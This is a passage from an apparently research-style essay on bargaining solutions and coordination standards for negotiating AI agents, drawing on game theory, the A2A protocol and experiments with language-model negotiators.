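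Once the agents share these inputs, the standard needs only one line to specify the solution. The solution usually picks a single payoff pair, but the utilitarian solution can produce ties. If each of B's units counted for 1.875 of A's, for instance, every deal on the edge from (8.4, 2.9) to (9.9, 2.1) would have the same weighted sum, and each agent could demand the end it prefers. Ties also occur when agents can't split or randomise. For example, two agents may have to divide a short errand and a long one, and each would rather take the short one. The standard could break ties by having the agents flip a coin that neither can rig, or take turns across a series of deals.

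The standard also has to define a breach clearly enough for both sides to recognise one. An agent that should demand 8.4 but demands 8.5 could be greedy, or it could have rounded differently or slightly misjudged B's payoffs. Some of Stastny and colleagues' agents punished partners for pursuing a different welfare function, which shows how harmful such confusion can be. Developers would need to agree on a margin of error and on a record of the negotiation that both agents can see. A wide margin prevents mistaken punishment but lets an agent take slightly more than its share in every deal.

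### Why shared beliefs matter

Two agents can agree on all of these items and still end up in conflict, because each has to guess what the other believes. In Clifton's example, one agent (the threatener) demands resources from another (the target) and threatens to attack if the target refuses. The target cannot tell whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the attack or is bluffing.

Suppose the target would lose 2 units of value by giving in and 10 if it were attacked. If it thinks the threat is real with probability p, its expected loss from refusing is 10p. It should give in only if 10p is more than 2, which means p is above 20%.

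An attack is the worst outcome for both sides, so a threatener that can commit to attacking if the target refuses will do so only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose the target would lose 10 in an attack, and the threatener believes the target sees a 30% chance that refusing would lead to one. The threatener predicts that the target will give up 2 to avoid an expected loss of 3, so it commits. But the target's actual estimate is 10%, which makes its expected loss from refusing only 1. The target refuses and the threatener attacks. A shared bargaining solution would not have prevented this, because the threatener was mistaken about the target's beliefs, not about what would be fair.

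If both agents use the same estimate and know that they do, the attack, which is the worst outcome, never happens. If that estimate is 10%, the threatener foresees the refusal and makes no binding threat. If it is 30%, the target gives in and loses 2, so shared beliefs don't protect the target from extortion.

Game theorists usually handle private information by assuming that all players start from the same probabilities, called a common prior. Clifton sees no reason to expect agents from different developers to share one. Torges adds that an agent's starting beliefs could depend on accidents of training, such as its random initial settings or the partners it met. Experience may not correct these beliefs, because what an agent observes of others often fits several accounts of how they would behave.

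If the agents reported their estimates and used the average, the target in this example would want to report a low number so that the threatener expects a refusal. Clifton suggests that developers could instead agree on a loss function, a formula that measures how badly an estimate fits the evidence both agents have seen. Both agents would then adopt the estimate with the smallest loss.

Suppose a public record shows that 15 of 100 comparable threats were real. If the loss function is the average squared error, the best-fitting estimate of the chance that a threat is real is 15%, which is low enough for the target to refuse. But developers would also have to agree on which threats are comparable, because rules about evidence, like rules about units, can decide who gains. If they counted only 50 of the 100 cases and all 15 real threats were among them, the estimate would be 30% and the target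 would give in.

### What today's agent protocols cover

Rival companies have already agreed on standards for agents, mainly for communication. Google launched one of the main protocols, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 for agents built by different companies. More than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, now back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, took over the project in August 2026.

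The first stable version of A2A dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four things the protocol standardises. An agent card lists what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with a status, such as working, completed or rejected. A message carries text, files or data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The agents do not see each other's tools, memory or plans.

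An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* mentioned negotiation, but only over whether agents would exchange text, files or structured data, not over the terms of a deal. Yet agents already use A2A for commerce. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it so that shoppers' and merchants' agents can communicate about products, prices and deliveries, while a separate protocol authorises the payment. Agents can use A2A to communicate any price they agree on.

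The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Its July 2026 version changed how requests are sent and how servers check permissions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but added no rules for bargaining.

Public standards work has a similar focus. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, met in July 2026 to discuss starting a working group on agent communication. The draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a show of hands of 154 to 51 for forming the group, but 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. The discussion was mostly about how agents can keep track of context during long interactions. An earlier IETF proposal, *Agent Communication Protocols*, describes sessions that would carry data such as chat messages and tool results.

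The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants standards that build public trust in agents and help them work together. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). A bargaining standard could fit among the industry-led standards, but it is not one of the initiative's stated aims.

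These efforts show that competitors can agree on technical rules for their agents. A bargaining solution may be harder to agree on because, unlike most message formats, it determines who gets more from a deal.

### Adding negotiation rules to A2A

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes an extension to A2A that would cover some of what is missing. It includes templates for bargaining and for auctions. In the bargaining template, every offer includes a turn number, a deadline and a proposed share of each item, and neither agent may change the deadline. A program between the two agents checks each message before passing it on and returns any that breaks a firm rule. If a message follows the rules but looks like a mistake, for instance because an agent has offered itself less than before, the program passes it on with a warning.

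These rules govern the form of the offers and leave the division to the agents. An agent could obey all of them while holding out for its utilitarian share against a partner that insists on equal gains. To enforce a bargaining solution, the checking program would need both sides' payoffs, which are private in this design. The program also can't detect manipulation through ordinary language in a message that otherwise follows the template.

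In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. In the basic version, one agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent's values were reversed. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it values more, so each gets a value of 200. All four solutions from the running example would choose this deal. An even split of both goods gives each agent only 150, or 75% of what it gets under the best deal.

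The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout. The last two columns of the table cover only the trials that the researchers' software recognised as agreements.

| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average share of best total | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | about 97% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
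| Llama 3.1 8B | Template | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Template and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Template | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Template and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

In free conversation, both models did about as well on average as if they had split each good evenly. The template clearly improved Scout's deals but made little difference to the smaller model's average. The researchers say the checking program's main benefit was more consistent results. The evidence for this is convincing for the smaller model, whose standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 points. Scout's fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be chance with 30 trials. In the basic version, all four solutions choose the same deal, so value was lost there because agents failed to find it. A shared solution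 would therefore help only if the agents could work out what it recommends.

The auction experiment used the second-price rule from the telephone example, but with bidders who wanted to buy. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. An agent can do no better than bid its true value. In 30 trials with each model, the agent that valued the item most always won. Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, while the smaller model's was 90 only once and otherwise varied between 75 and 100.

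The smaller model's errors did no harm because any bid above 65 was enough to win and the winner's bid did not affect the price. If another bidder had valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have lost. A developer who checked only whether the right agent won would have noticed no difference between the two models. A bargaining standard would therefore require tests of how agents apply the rule, repeated whenever a company changes the model behind its agent.

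In a third experiment, three agents had to divide five tasks. Only 1 of 24 trials ended in agreement, and that agreement achieved 52% of the best possible result. All three agents had to accept the same assignment within six rounds, while each knew only its own costs. The researchers found that they had given the agents the same strict instructions in every condition, so the planned comparison between conditions would not have worked. They also ran out of computing quota before finishing. The results are therefore weak evidence about negotiation standards, though they suggest that going from two parties to three can make agreement much harder.

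The experiments are also limited because each model bargained only with copies of itself, and both models came from one developer, Meta. A standard would have to work between agents from different developers.

### Knowing the payoffs and acting on them

A bargaining solution is only useful if agents act on the payoffs they know, and the models in an experiment by Cosentino and colleagues often failed to do this. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these terms. In some conditions, the buyer, the seller or both also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with the model Qwen3-235B.

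Halfway through the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's priorities were correct. But when only the seller received a summary, the seller's average payoff fell from 0.446 to 0.402 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted and got little in return. For instance, they agreed to the buyer's preferred model or interior without charging noticeably more.

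The researchers also measured how far each deal was from the Pareto frontier and from the Nash solution. When both agents received summaries, the average distance to the frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053, but the distance to the Nash solution fell only from 0.240 to 0.228. Knowing more about each other's preferences helped the agents find less wasteful deals, but it didn't bring them much closer to the Nash solution.

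In another condition, informed agents had to write a plan before each offer, stating what they would concede and what they wanted in return. The distance to the Nash solution was then 0.207, and the difference was again small enough to be due to chance. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

Nobody told these agents to aim for the Nash solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have applied it on request. It does suggest that a standard should not rely on models to turn payoffs into the right offers during a conversation. Torges mentions that a third party might develop a bargaining module for developers to build into their systems. Each agent could report its payoffs to this module, an ordinary program that would calculate the agreed solution and return the deal. The language models would then only have to work out what their principals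 want, which was already difficult for the agents in Anthropic's book market.

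## Why agreement might be easier before deployment

A shared rule can work to some extent even if nobody enforces it. If developers publicly name one bargaining solution, and each expects the others to build it into their AI systems, each does best to build it in too. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this reasoning in 1960. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) surveys how experimenters have tested it since.

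In one of Schelling's examples, two army commanders want to avoid a battle but can't talk to each other. They need to stop advancing at the same line, and many lines would do. If a river runs between them, each can expect the other to stop there. Even if the river leaves one commander with less land, he does best to stop at it, because crossing it means a battle. The river is a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the other to find it obvious.

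A named rule could play the same part in the demand game. Every point on the frontier of the running example is an equilibrium, so A can't work out from the payoffs alone which demand to expect from B. Once both sides know that the standard is the Nash solution, A expects B to demand 2.9 and can do no better than demand 8.4. If the standard were the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead, the same reasoning would lead A to demand 6.8 and B to demand 3.4. This would work even if the rule weren't the best one, as long as both sides recognised it.

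Schelling thought that focal points matter even when bargainers can talk. If the talks have a deadline, each side must make a final demand at that point without hearing the other's. If both know which outcome would stand out then, neither has a reason to accept less beforehand than that outcome would give it.

Bargaining solutions stand out because of their payoffs, such as an equal split or the largest total, unlike a river, which is a focal point for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Torges suggests that solutions with attractive properties could become focal points for developers if safety researchers promoted them. But each of the four solutions in the running example stands out by a different measure.

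### What developers do not yet know

Torges argues that today's developers are better placed to agree on a rule than the agents they will build, because the developers know less about what they will want, which solution would suit them and what each possible agreement would lead to. They can be much surer that they want to avoid a serious conflict. Their uncertainty makes the expected differences between the rules smaller, but it doesn't reduce the value of having a shared rule. At the extreme, they face a pure coordination game, in which any rule is equally good for both as long as they choose the same one, and people can usually solve such games by talking.

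The running example shows how uncertain developers must be about their agents' future positions for this to work. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its agents will be in A's position or B's, and values a unit of payoff equally in either. The table gives its average payoff across the two positions under each solution.

| Chance of being in A's position | Egalitarian | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | Utilitarian |
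|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.10 | 5.10 | 5.65 | 6.00 |
| 80% | 4.10 | 6.12 | 7.30 | 8.34 |
| 20% | 4.10 | 4.08 | 4.00 | 3.66 |

If each developer has an even chance of being in A's position, both prefer the utilitarian solution. They still agree as long as each expects to be in A's position at least 35% of the time. If the first developer's chance is 80% and the second's is 20%, they disagree, because the second does best under the egalitarian solution. But if each then builds in its own preferred solution, the first averages only 0.42 and the second 0.82, because their demands are incompatible whenever the first is in A's position. Each would do far better if both used the other's preferred solution. Partial ignorance about their future positions can therefore remove the disagreement, and where some disagreement remains, both still have a strong reason to settle it.

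Torges expects human psychology to help as well. People tend to care more about a loss than an equal gain, and they are not very sensitive to differences between very large numbers. Human negotiators may therefore care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a larger share of an enormous surplus. AI systems may have fewer such biases, and their training may already have fixed which rules they will accept.

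Torges also draws on the political scientist Oran Young, who in 1989 compared negotiators who know where the Pareto frontier is with those who don't. Negotiators who know aim for the point on it that suits them best, and use threats and commitments to get there. Those who don't know have to look together for deals that help both. They may miss some possible gains, but Young thought they were less likely to end up in "protracted stalemates". In the running example, such negotiators might settle on (6, 3). A would get 0.8 less and B 0.4 less than at the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, but these losses are small compared with what both would lose by ending up at (0, 0).

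This protection covers only the developers' own negotiation. The rule they choose is a formula that their agents will apply later, when the frontier may be fully known. A developer that signed without knowing the frontier may then find that the rule puts it at a great disadvantage.

### Does the dispute only move up a level?

Torges objected that if the choice of rule were left to the agents, they would have to bargain over it. Any method of settling that dispute would also favour one of them, so the incompatibility problems go "all the way down".

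The objection applies to developers too, and Torges accepts that any agreement would benefit some of them more than others. But developers can meet repeatedly, and if a meeting fails they lose time, whereas a failed negotiation between their powerful agents could start a conflict. If developers are also unsure who would gain, their dispute over the rule will be milder than the later disputes the rule is meant to prevent.

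When developers do know which rule they prefer, Torges models their choice as the game Bach or Stravinsky. Whether they agree depends on timing.

If one developer moves first and the other can see its choice, they should end up agreeing. Once A's developer has released agents that demand 8.4, B's developer does best to accept 2.9. But B's developer would also accept 2.1 if A's agents demanded the utilitarian 9.9, so the first mover can choose the bargaining solution that suits it, which rewards haste. Torges sees the same drawback in requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones. This would make later systems compatible with the first, but it might also encourage developers to race to be first.

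If both developers choose at the same time, the theory doesn't firmly predict whether their choices will match. A developer could avoid this uncertainty by publicly and credibly committing to a rule, which effectively lets it move first.

Even a non-binding announcement can have a large effect. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues with a game of this type, in which the favoured player got 600 points and the other 200. When both chose at once, they reached the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when the first player chose earlier, even though the second couldn't see the choice, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. The message worked well when only one side could send it. If two developers announced different rules, they would still have to settle on one.

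With repeated releases, the outcome is again uncertain. Once developers have matched, neither gains by switching alone. Before that, each may refuse to match for a while, hoping the other gives way. In the running example, suppose the developers currently use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and A's developer wants the Nash solution. If one round without a deal would persuade B's developer to switch, A loses 6.8 in that round and gains 1.6 in every later one, so it comes out ahead after five more rounds. In the reverse case, B would lose 2.9 and then gain 0.5 a round, coming out ahead after six. Holding out is more tempting the longer the developers expect to deal with each other.

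Torges associates simultaneous choice with a close race and repeated choice with a series of improved versions. Agreement is almost certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and a developer with a large enough lead might not need to bargain.

Developers who have never heard of the problem might still solve it by trial and error, adjusting their agents after bad encounters until the agents work well together. This only works if there are failures for developers to notice. Language models almost always reached a deal in Liang and Xu's experiment, so developers get little warning of a clash.

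### What developers can find out in 2026

Torges's argument weakens as developers learn which rule would favour them. They can now test this cheaply by having their models bargain with rivals' models. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, averaging each model's results as buyer and seller, Gemini-3-Pro took about 56% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max. GPT-5.2 took about 54% against Qwen3-Max. A standard that split the surplus evenly would have given Google's users less, Alibaba's more and OpenAI's about the same.

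These figures come from one set of prompts and one generation of models, so they are weak evidence of who will have the advantage in a few years. Each company's agents also buy in some deals and sell in others, which brings many developers close to the even chances in the first row of the table. Developers could keep more of this uncertainty by agreeing now on a rule that takes effect only after several more generations of models. Their positions may be clearer in a serious conflict, where a developer that expects to have the more powerful system already has a reason to favour rules that reward power.

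Developers probably know more about their own position than about their rivals'. An experiment with people suggests that this imbalance is awkward. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 118 participants saw pictures of a table with two discs. Each participant claimed discs without communicating with a partner. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. Otherwise, each earned the value of the discs they had claimed. When each player had a different disc nearer to them, "take the nearer disc" was an obvious rule.

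When every disc was worth £10 to both players, two randomly paired participants would have made compatible claims 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen discs at random. The next table shows the results when the discs had different values.

| What the players knew | Discs worth £10 and £11 | Discs worth £5 and £16 |
|---|---|---|
| All values, and both preferred the same disc | 58% | 52% |
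| Only the values to themselves | 52% | 51% |
| The two amounts, but not which disc was worth which | 64% | 62% |

Complete ignorance helped, as Torges would expect, but players still fell short of the 80% they reached when no conflict was possible. Players who knew only their own values did no better than players who knew everything. Of those who knew only their own values and claimed a single disc worth £5 or £16 to them, 82% took the more valuable one, even though knowing its value couldn't help them match. Unlike these players, developers can talk, so they should do better. But the result suggests that ignorance about rivals may not help a developer that knows what it wants for itself.

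### How small a difference can spoil a focal point

Even a very small conflict of interest can weaken a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of people choose between X and Y without communicating, and paid both if they made the same choice. When each player got $5 for any match, 76% chose X, so two randomly chosen players would match 64% of the time.

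The researchers then made one player's payment slightly larger, so that X favoured one player and Y the other. With $5.10 for the favoured player and $5 for the other, the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, well below the 50% that choosing by coin toss would produce. With $6 or $10 for the favoured player, it was 46% or 47%. In the $5.10 version, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did. Many players on both sides may have failed to match because they were trying to accommodate each other.

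Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that people matched more often for more money when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. In the unequal games, higher stakes also widened the gap between the players' payoffs, so the experiment doesn't test Torges's suggestion that fear of a catastrophe could outweigh a dispute over shares. It does suggest that high stakes alone won't make developers agree.

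Other findings are more encouraging. Developers are organisations, and in a 2019 study by Sitzia and Zheng, groups of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed little. People also pay more attention to payoffs than to labels when they can see and respond to each other's claims. In a 2014 experiment, pairs given 90 seconds to negotiate rarely left anything unclaimed, and then tried to keep the division as equal as possible. When an equal division was impossible, labels mattered mainly in deciding who got the larger share. This favours a rule with a recognisable rationale over one that has only an official name.

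The same rule may not appeal equally to everyone. In a 2014 study by Jackson and Xing, players from India were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to one towards an equal outcome. If developers in different countries differ in similar ways, the organisation that names a standard would also have to consider how developers abroad might respond to it.

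### When two principles compete

Bargainers often have more than one reasonable principle to appeal to, and what they know can determine which they choose. In a type of experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues developed, two people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which might be $20 for one player and $5 for the other. With those prizes, fifty tickets each would be worth an average of $10 to the first player and $2.50 to the second. Giving the first player 20 tickets and the second 80 would make both shares worth an average of $4.

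Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested how each bargainer's information affected agreements. Every player knew their own prize, and the researchers varied who also knew the other player's. When the player with the smaller prize knew only that prize, agreements tended towards 50 tickets each. When that player knew both prizes, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings.

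This supports agreeing early, since a player had to know that the second principle would help before asking for it. It also suggests that an early agreement might become harder to maintain if a developer later discovers it has the smaller prize, because that developer would then have both a motive to seek a different rule and a respectable argument for one.

When both principles are visible, people often compromise. In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016), 172 people played department heads dividing a salary budget. The higher performer had received 75% in the past, so one player could appeal to precedent and the other to equality. In one version, the higher performer could end the discussion with a final offer that the other had to accept or reject. This power helped the higher performer, but most settlements still gave them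 between 50% and 75%. Similarly, a leading developer might move a standard in its own favour, but perhaps only within the range of rules that others consider defensible.

### Whether a named rule lasts

In an experiment by Binmore and colleagues, getting people to start with a rule was easier than getting them to keep it. The experiment used the feasible set of the running example. Groups of 12 played the demand game for lottery tickets, with each person taking A's position about half the time. They first played 10 practice rounds against computer opponents that gradually moved towards one of the four solutions, then 40 rounds with one another, changing partners each time.

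By the end of practice, the typical player was demanding something close to the chosen solution, whichever it was. The next table shows the average distance, in lottery tickets, between the groups' median demands and that solution at the start and end of the real rounds.

| Solution used in practice | Groups | First two real rounds | Last two real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 5 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
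| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 3 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash | 3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Utilitarian | 5 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

The groups that started near the egalitarian solution ended with median demands of 6.35 to 7.2 for A and 3.35 to 3.6 for B, close to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The groups that started near the utilitarian solution began to move away from it within the first few real rounds.

The reason is that Binmore and colleagues blurred the edge of the feasible set, as Nash had done in his smoothing argument. All four solutions would have been equilibria if the edge had been sharp, but with the blurred edge the equilibria ran only from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5), which excluded the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions. In the first real rounds, one side could typically gain about half a ticket per round, worth about five cents, by changing its demand. By the end, the typical gain had fallen to about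 a third of a cent.

The utilitarian result shows a limit of the argument from ignorance. Because the players changed positions, they would all have earned the most on average by keeping to the utilitarian solution, as would a developer equally likely to end up in any position. They left it anyway because each could gain in the current round by asking for something different. Ignorance can make people agree on a rule without giving them a reason to follow it once they know their position.

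A marker on the players' screens showed how many tickets each possible demand would earn on average if the others repeated their last demands. Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made optimising the obvious thing to do. But when they removed the marker in five further groups, all starting near the egalitarian solution, those groups drifted away from it too.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the players what amount would be fair for each side. Each group's median answer closely followed the outcome its own play had ended on, whichever solution it had practised. The link was much weaker for individuals, and only 35% of the 252 players thought that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation. If developers and their customers respond in the same way, a standard doesn't need to match existing ideas of fairness at first. People may come to see it as fair if agents keep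 using it for a while.

### Conventions that nobody chooses

If developers don't choose a rule, their agents may still settle on one through repeated dealings. Economists have modelled this process with two large populations whose members meet in random pairs. Each pair gets nothing unless both name the same division. Members usually choose whatever would have worked best against the other population's recent choices, but they occasionally make errors. In the very long run, the populations spend nearly all their time at the convention that errors are least likely to upset.

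*Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, by Hwang, Lim and colleagues, shows that which convention survives depends on the kind of errors people make. Two of the results in the table originated there, and the others come from earlier work by the economist Peyton Young and by Naidu, Hwang and Bowles.

| | Errors in either direction | Errors only by asking for more |
|---|---|---|
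| **All errors equally likely** | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash |
| **Costly errors less likely** | "Logit bargaining solution" | Egalitarian |

Suppose all errors are equally likely and can go in either direction. If everyone in the running example uses the egalitarian division, but some B agents mistakenly offer A everything, an A agent can keep asking for 4.1, or ask for 10 and hope to meet one of those B agents. Asking for 10 becomes the better choice once 29% of B agents make this error. The utilitarian convention breaks down when about 30% of A agents make errors, and the Nash convention breaks down at an error rate of 37%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky convention is the most robust, withstanding errors by up to 40% of either population.

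The egalitarian solution emerges instead when agents make an error less often the more they would lose by it, and experiment only by asking for more. Agents that receive little are then the most likely to experiment, because they have little to lose, so the most durable convention is the one that leaves the poorer side as well off as possible. Under the logit bargaining solution, which was new to the literature, improving the best deal a side could get can, strangely, reduce what that side receives.

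Hwang and colleagues also observed 100 people in five sessions, each with two groups of 10 playing for up to 200 rounds. The players knew their own payoffs but not the other group's. They made 1,012 choices that were not best replies, and 83% of these could be read as attempts to get more. Such choices were more common when a player had less to lose. Both patterns suggest that play would settle on the egalitarian solution in the long run, but the sessions were too short to show it. Players settled on the Nash solution in three sessions, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in one and the egalitarian solution in one.

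In three pilot sessions, the players could see everyone's payoffs, and the players in each session settled on the egalitarian solution within a few rounds. Three sessions are too few to prove much, but the result complicates the argument that agreement is easier when people don't know the payoffs. People who share an idea of fairness may need to see the payoffs before they can use it to coordinate.

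AI agents may not make the same errors as these people. The seller agents in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment often conceded too much, so agents like them might err by conceding too much as well as too little, which would make the egalitarian solution less likely. Developers also replace their models often, and each new model may make different errors, so the convention could keep shifting before it reaches the long run that these theories describe.

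## Which bargaining solution to choose

Economists compare bargaining solutions by their axioms, the properties that a solution has in every bargaining problem. No solution satisfies every axiom that sounds reasonable. In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) stresses that an axiom may suit one kind of negotiation and not another, so the best choice depends on what the agents will bargain about.

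Stastny and colleagues name two requirements that are barely controversial: the deal should be on the Pareto frontier, and swapping the players' labels should make no difference. Even these exclude some deals. Suppose one deal is worth (15, 10) to the two sides and another is worth (1, 11). Neither is better for both sides, but swapping the labels turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10), so an impartial rule should prefer (15, 10). This test can't rank the four solutions in the running example, because each solution that gives A more than another also leaves the worse-off side with less.

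### What each solution guarantees

Most of the following comparison comes from Kıbrıs's survey.

| Axiom | What it requires | Egalitarian | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other deal is better for one side and at least as good for the other | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | If swapping the sides leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a fair tie-break |
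| Scale invariance | Changing the unit of one side's payoffs doesn't change the deal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing deals that the rule didn't choose doesn't change the deal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | New options don't hurt a side if the other side's maximum stays the same | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Strong monotonicity | New options never hurt either side | Yes | No | No | No |

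Nash proved that only his solution satisfies all four of the first axioms. The running example shows how the proof works. Dividing A's payoffs by 8.4 and B's by 2.9 moves the Nash point to (1, 1). No feasible deal then has payoffs that sum to more than 2, so the feasible set fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so a rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality must choose (1, 1) there. The actual feasible set is the triangle with some deals removed. Since (1, 1) is still available, the rule must also choose it there, by independence of irrelevant alternatives. By scale invariance, the rule must then choose (8.4, 2.9) in the original units.

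Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. If each payoff is measured as a fraction of that side's maximum, their point becomes (0.68, 0.68). The smaller set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.68, 0.68) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so the rule must choose (0.68, 0.68) from it. Adding the remaining deals changes neither side's maximum, so by individual monotonicity neither side's payoff may fall. No other deal gives both sides at least 0.68, so the rule must still choose (0.68, 0.68).

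A third proof, by Kalai in 1977, leads to the egalitarian solution, which satisfies strong monotonicity but not scale invariance. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules for learning agents as one "of axiom rather than of optimiser", so developers can't settle it through better training.

### When the unit of payoff changes

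Doubling B's numbers, as in the earlier example, changes the egalitarian and utilitarian deals but not the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals. If we triple them instead, the Nash solution still selects (8.4, 2.9) in the original units, because the product of the two payoffs triples for every deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still selects (6.8, 3.4), because B's maximum triples along with B's other payoffs.

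The utilitarian solution moves from (9.9, 2.1) to (8.4, 2.9), because the sum is now 9.9 + 6.3 = 16.2 at the first point and 8.4 + 8.7 = 17.1 at the second. The egalitarian solution must now give A three times B's original payoff, so it moves from (4.1, 4.1) to about (8.5, 2.8). A therefore gets slightly more under the egalitarian solution than under the utilitarian one, although before the change A did worst under the egalitarian solution and best under the utilitarian one. A company that backs either rule before anyone has fixed the units can't tell whether the rule will favour it.

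AI agents' payoffs often have no natural unit. A developer that trains an agent by reinforcement learning can choose the reward scale for reasons unrelated to bargaining. This choice does not affect which outcome the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions select.

Developers who like the utilitarian idea can rescale the payoffs before adding them. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues for relative utilitarianism, which sets each side's payoff to 0 at disagreement and 1 at its best deal, then maximises the sum. In the running example, (8.4, 2.9) has the highest sum, 0.84 + 0.58 = 1.42, just above 1.41 for (9.9, 2.1). The Nash solution selects the same deal here, but in other problems the two solutions can select very different deals.

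If the payoffs are amounts of money, they have a common unit, and the agents may be able to pay each other. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are dollars. The most profitable deal gives A $9.90 and B $2.10, and if A then pays B $3.90, each has $6. With payments, the agents can split the $12 however they like. The feasible set is now symmetric, so the egalitarian, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash solutions all give each side $6. The utilitarian solution selects the same underlying deal but doesn't determine the payment. Allowing payments can favor one side. Here, B gets more than under any of the four original solutions, and A gets less than under three of them.

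Payments aren't always possible. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) describes two siblings who inherit two objects and both prefer the same one. If the sibling who gets it has no money to compensate the other, the siblings may have to choose between an unequal division and selling both objects for less than they are worth to the family.

Scale invariance also has a drawback. Payoffs that reflect how people feel about gambles also reflect their fear of losing a deal. Suppose two agents divide $100. A's payoff is the number of dollars it gets, while B's is the square root of that number because B's principal is cautious. The Nash solution gives B $33.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it $38.20. Kıbrıs reports a general result from 1981 that under either solution, a bargainer gains when the other side becomes more averse to risk. A person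 who badly needs a deal would therefore get less from it. If the standard used dollars as both sides' payoffs, each would get $50.

### When new options appear

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the Nash solution because new options can hurt the side they seem to help. Suppose the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), with A's payoff listed first. The Nash solution gives each side 0.75. Now suppose the set grows to have corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). For any given payoff to A, the most B can get is at least as high as before, and usually higher. If A gets 0.75, B can now get 0.775. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so B's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

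Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), which has the highest available product, 0.7, and B's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The utilitarian solution makes the same move. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give each side about 0.77, so both gain.

This is a practical problem for an AI standard because better models and tools will keep adding new kinds of deal. Under the Nash solution, B's developer could have a reason to oppose an upgrade that would let both sides gain. Even under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B is sure not to lose from new deals only if A's maximum stays the same. In the earlier case, B's developer ruled out every deal that gives A more than 8.4. If both agents accept that restriction, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about (6.0, 3.6). If B's developer then allows those deals, the solution becomes (6.8, 3.4), and B loses 0.2. The egalitarian solution is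 (4.1, 4.1) in both cases.

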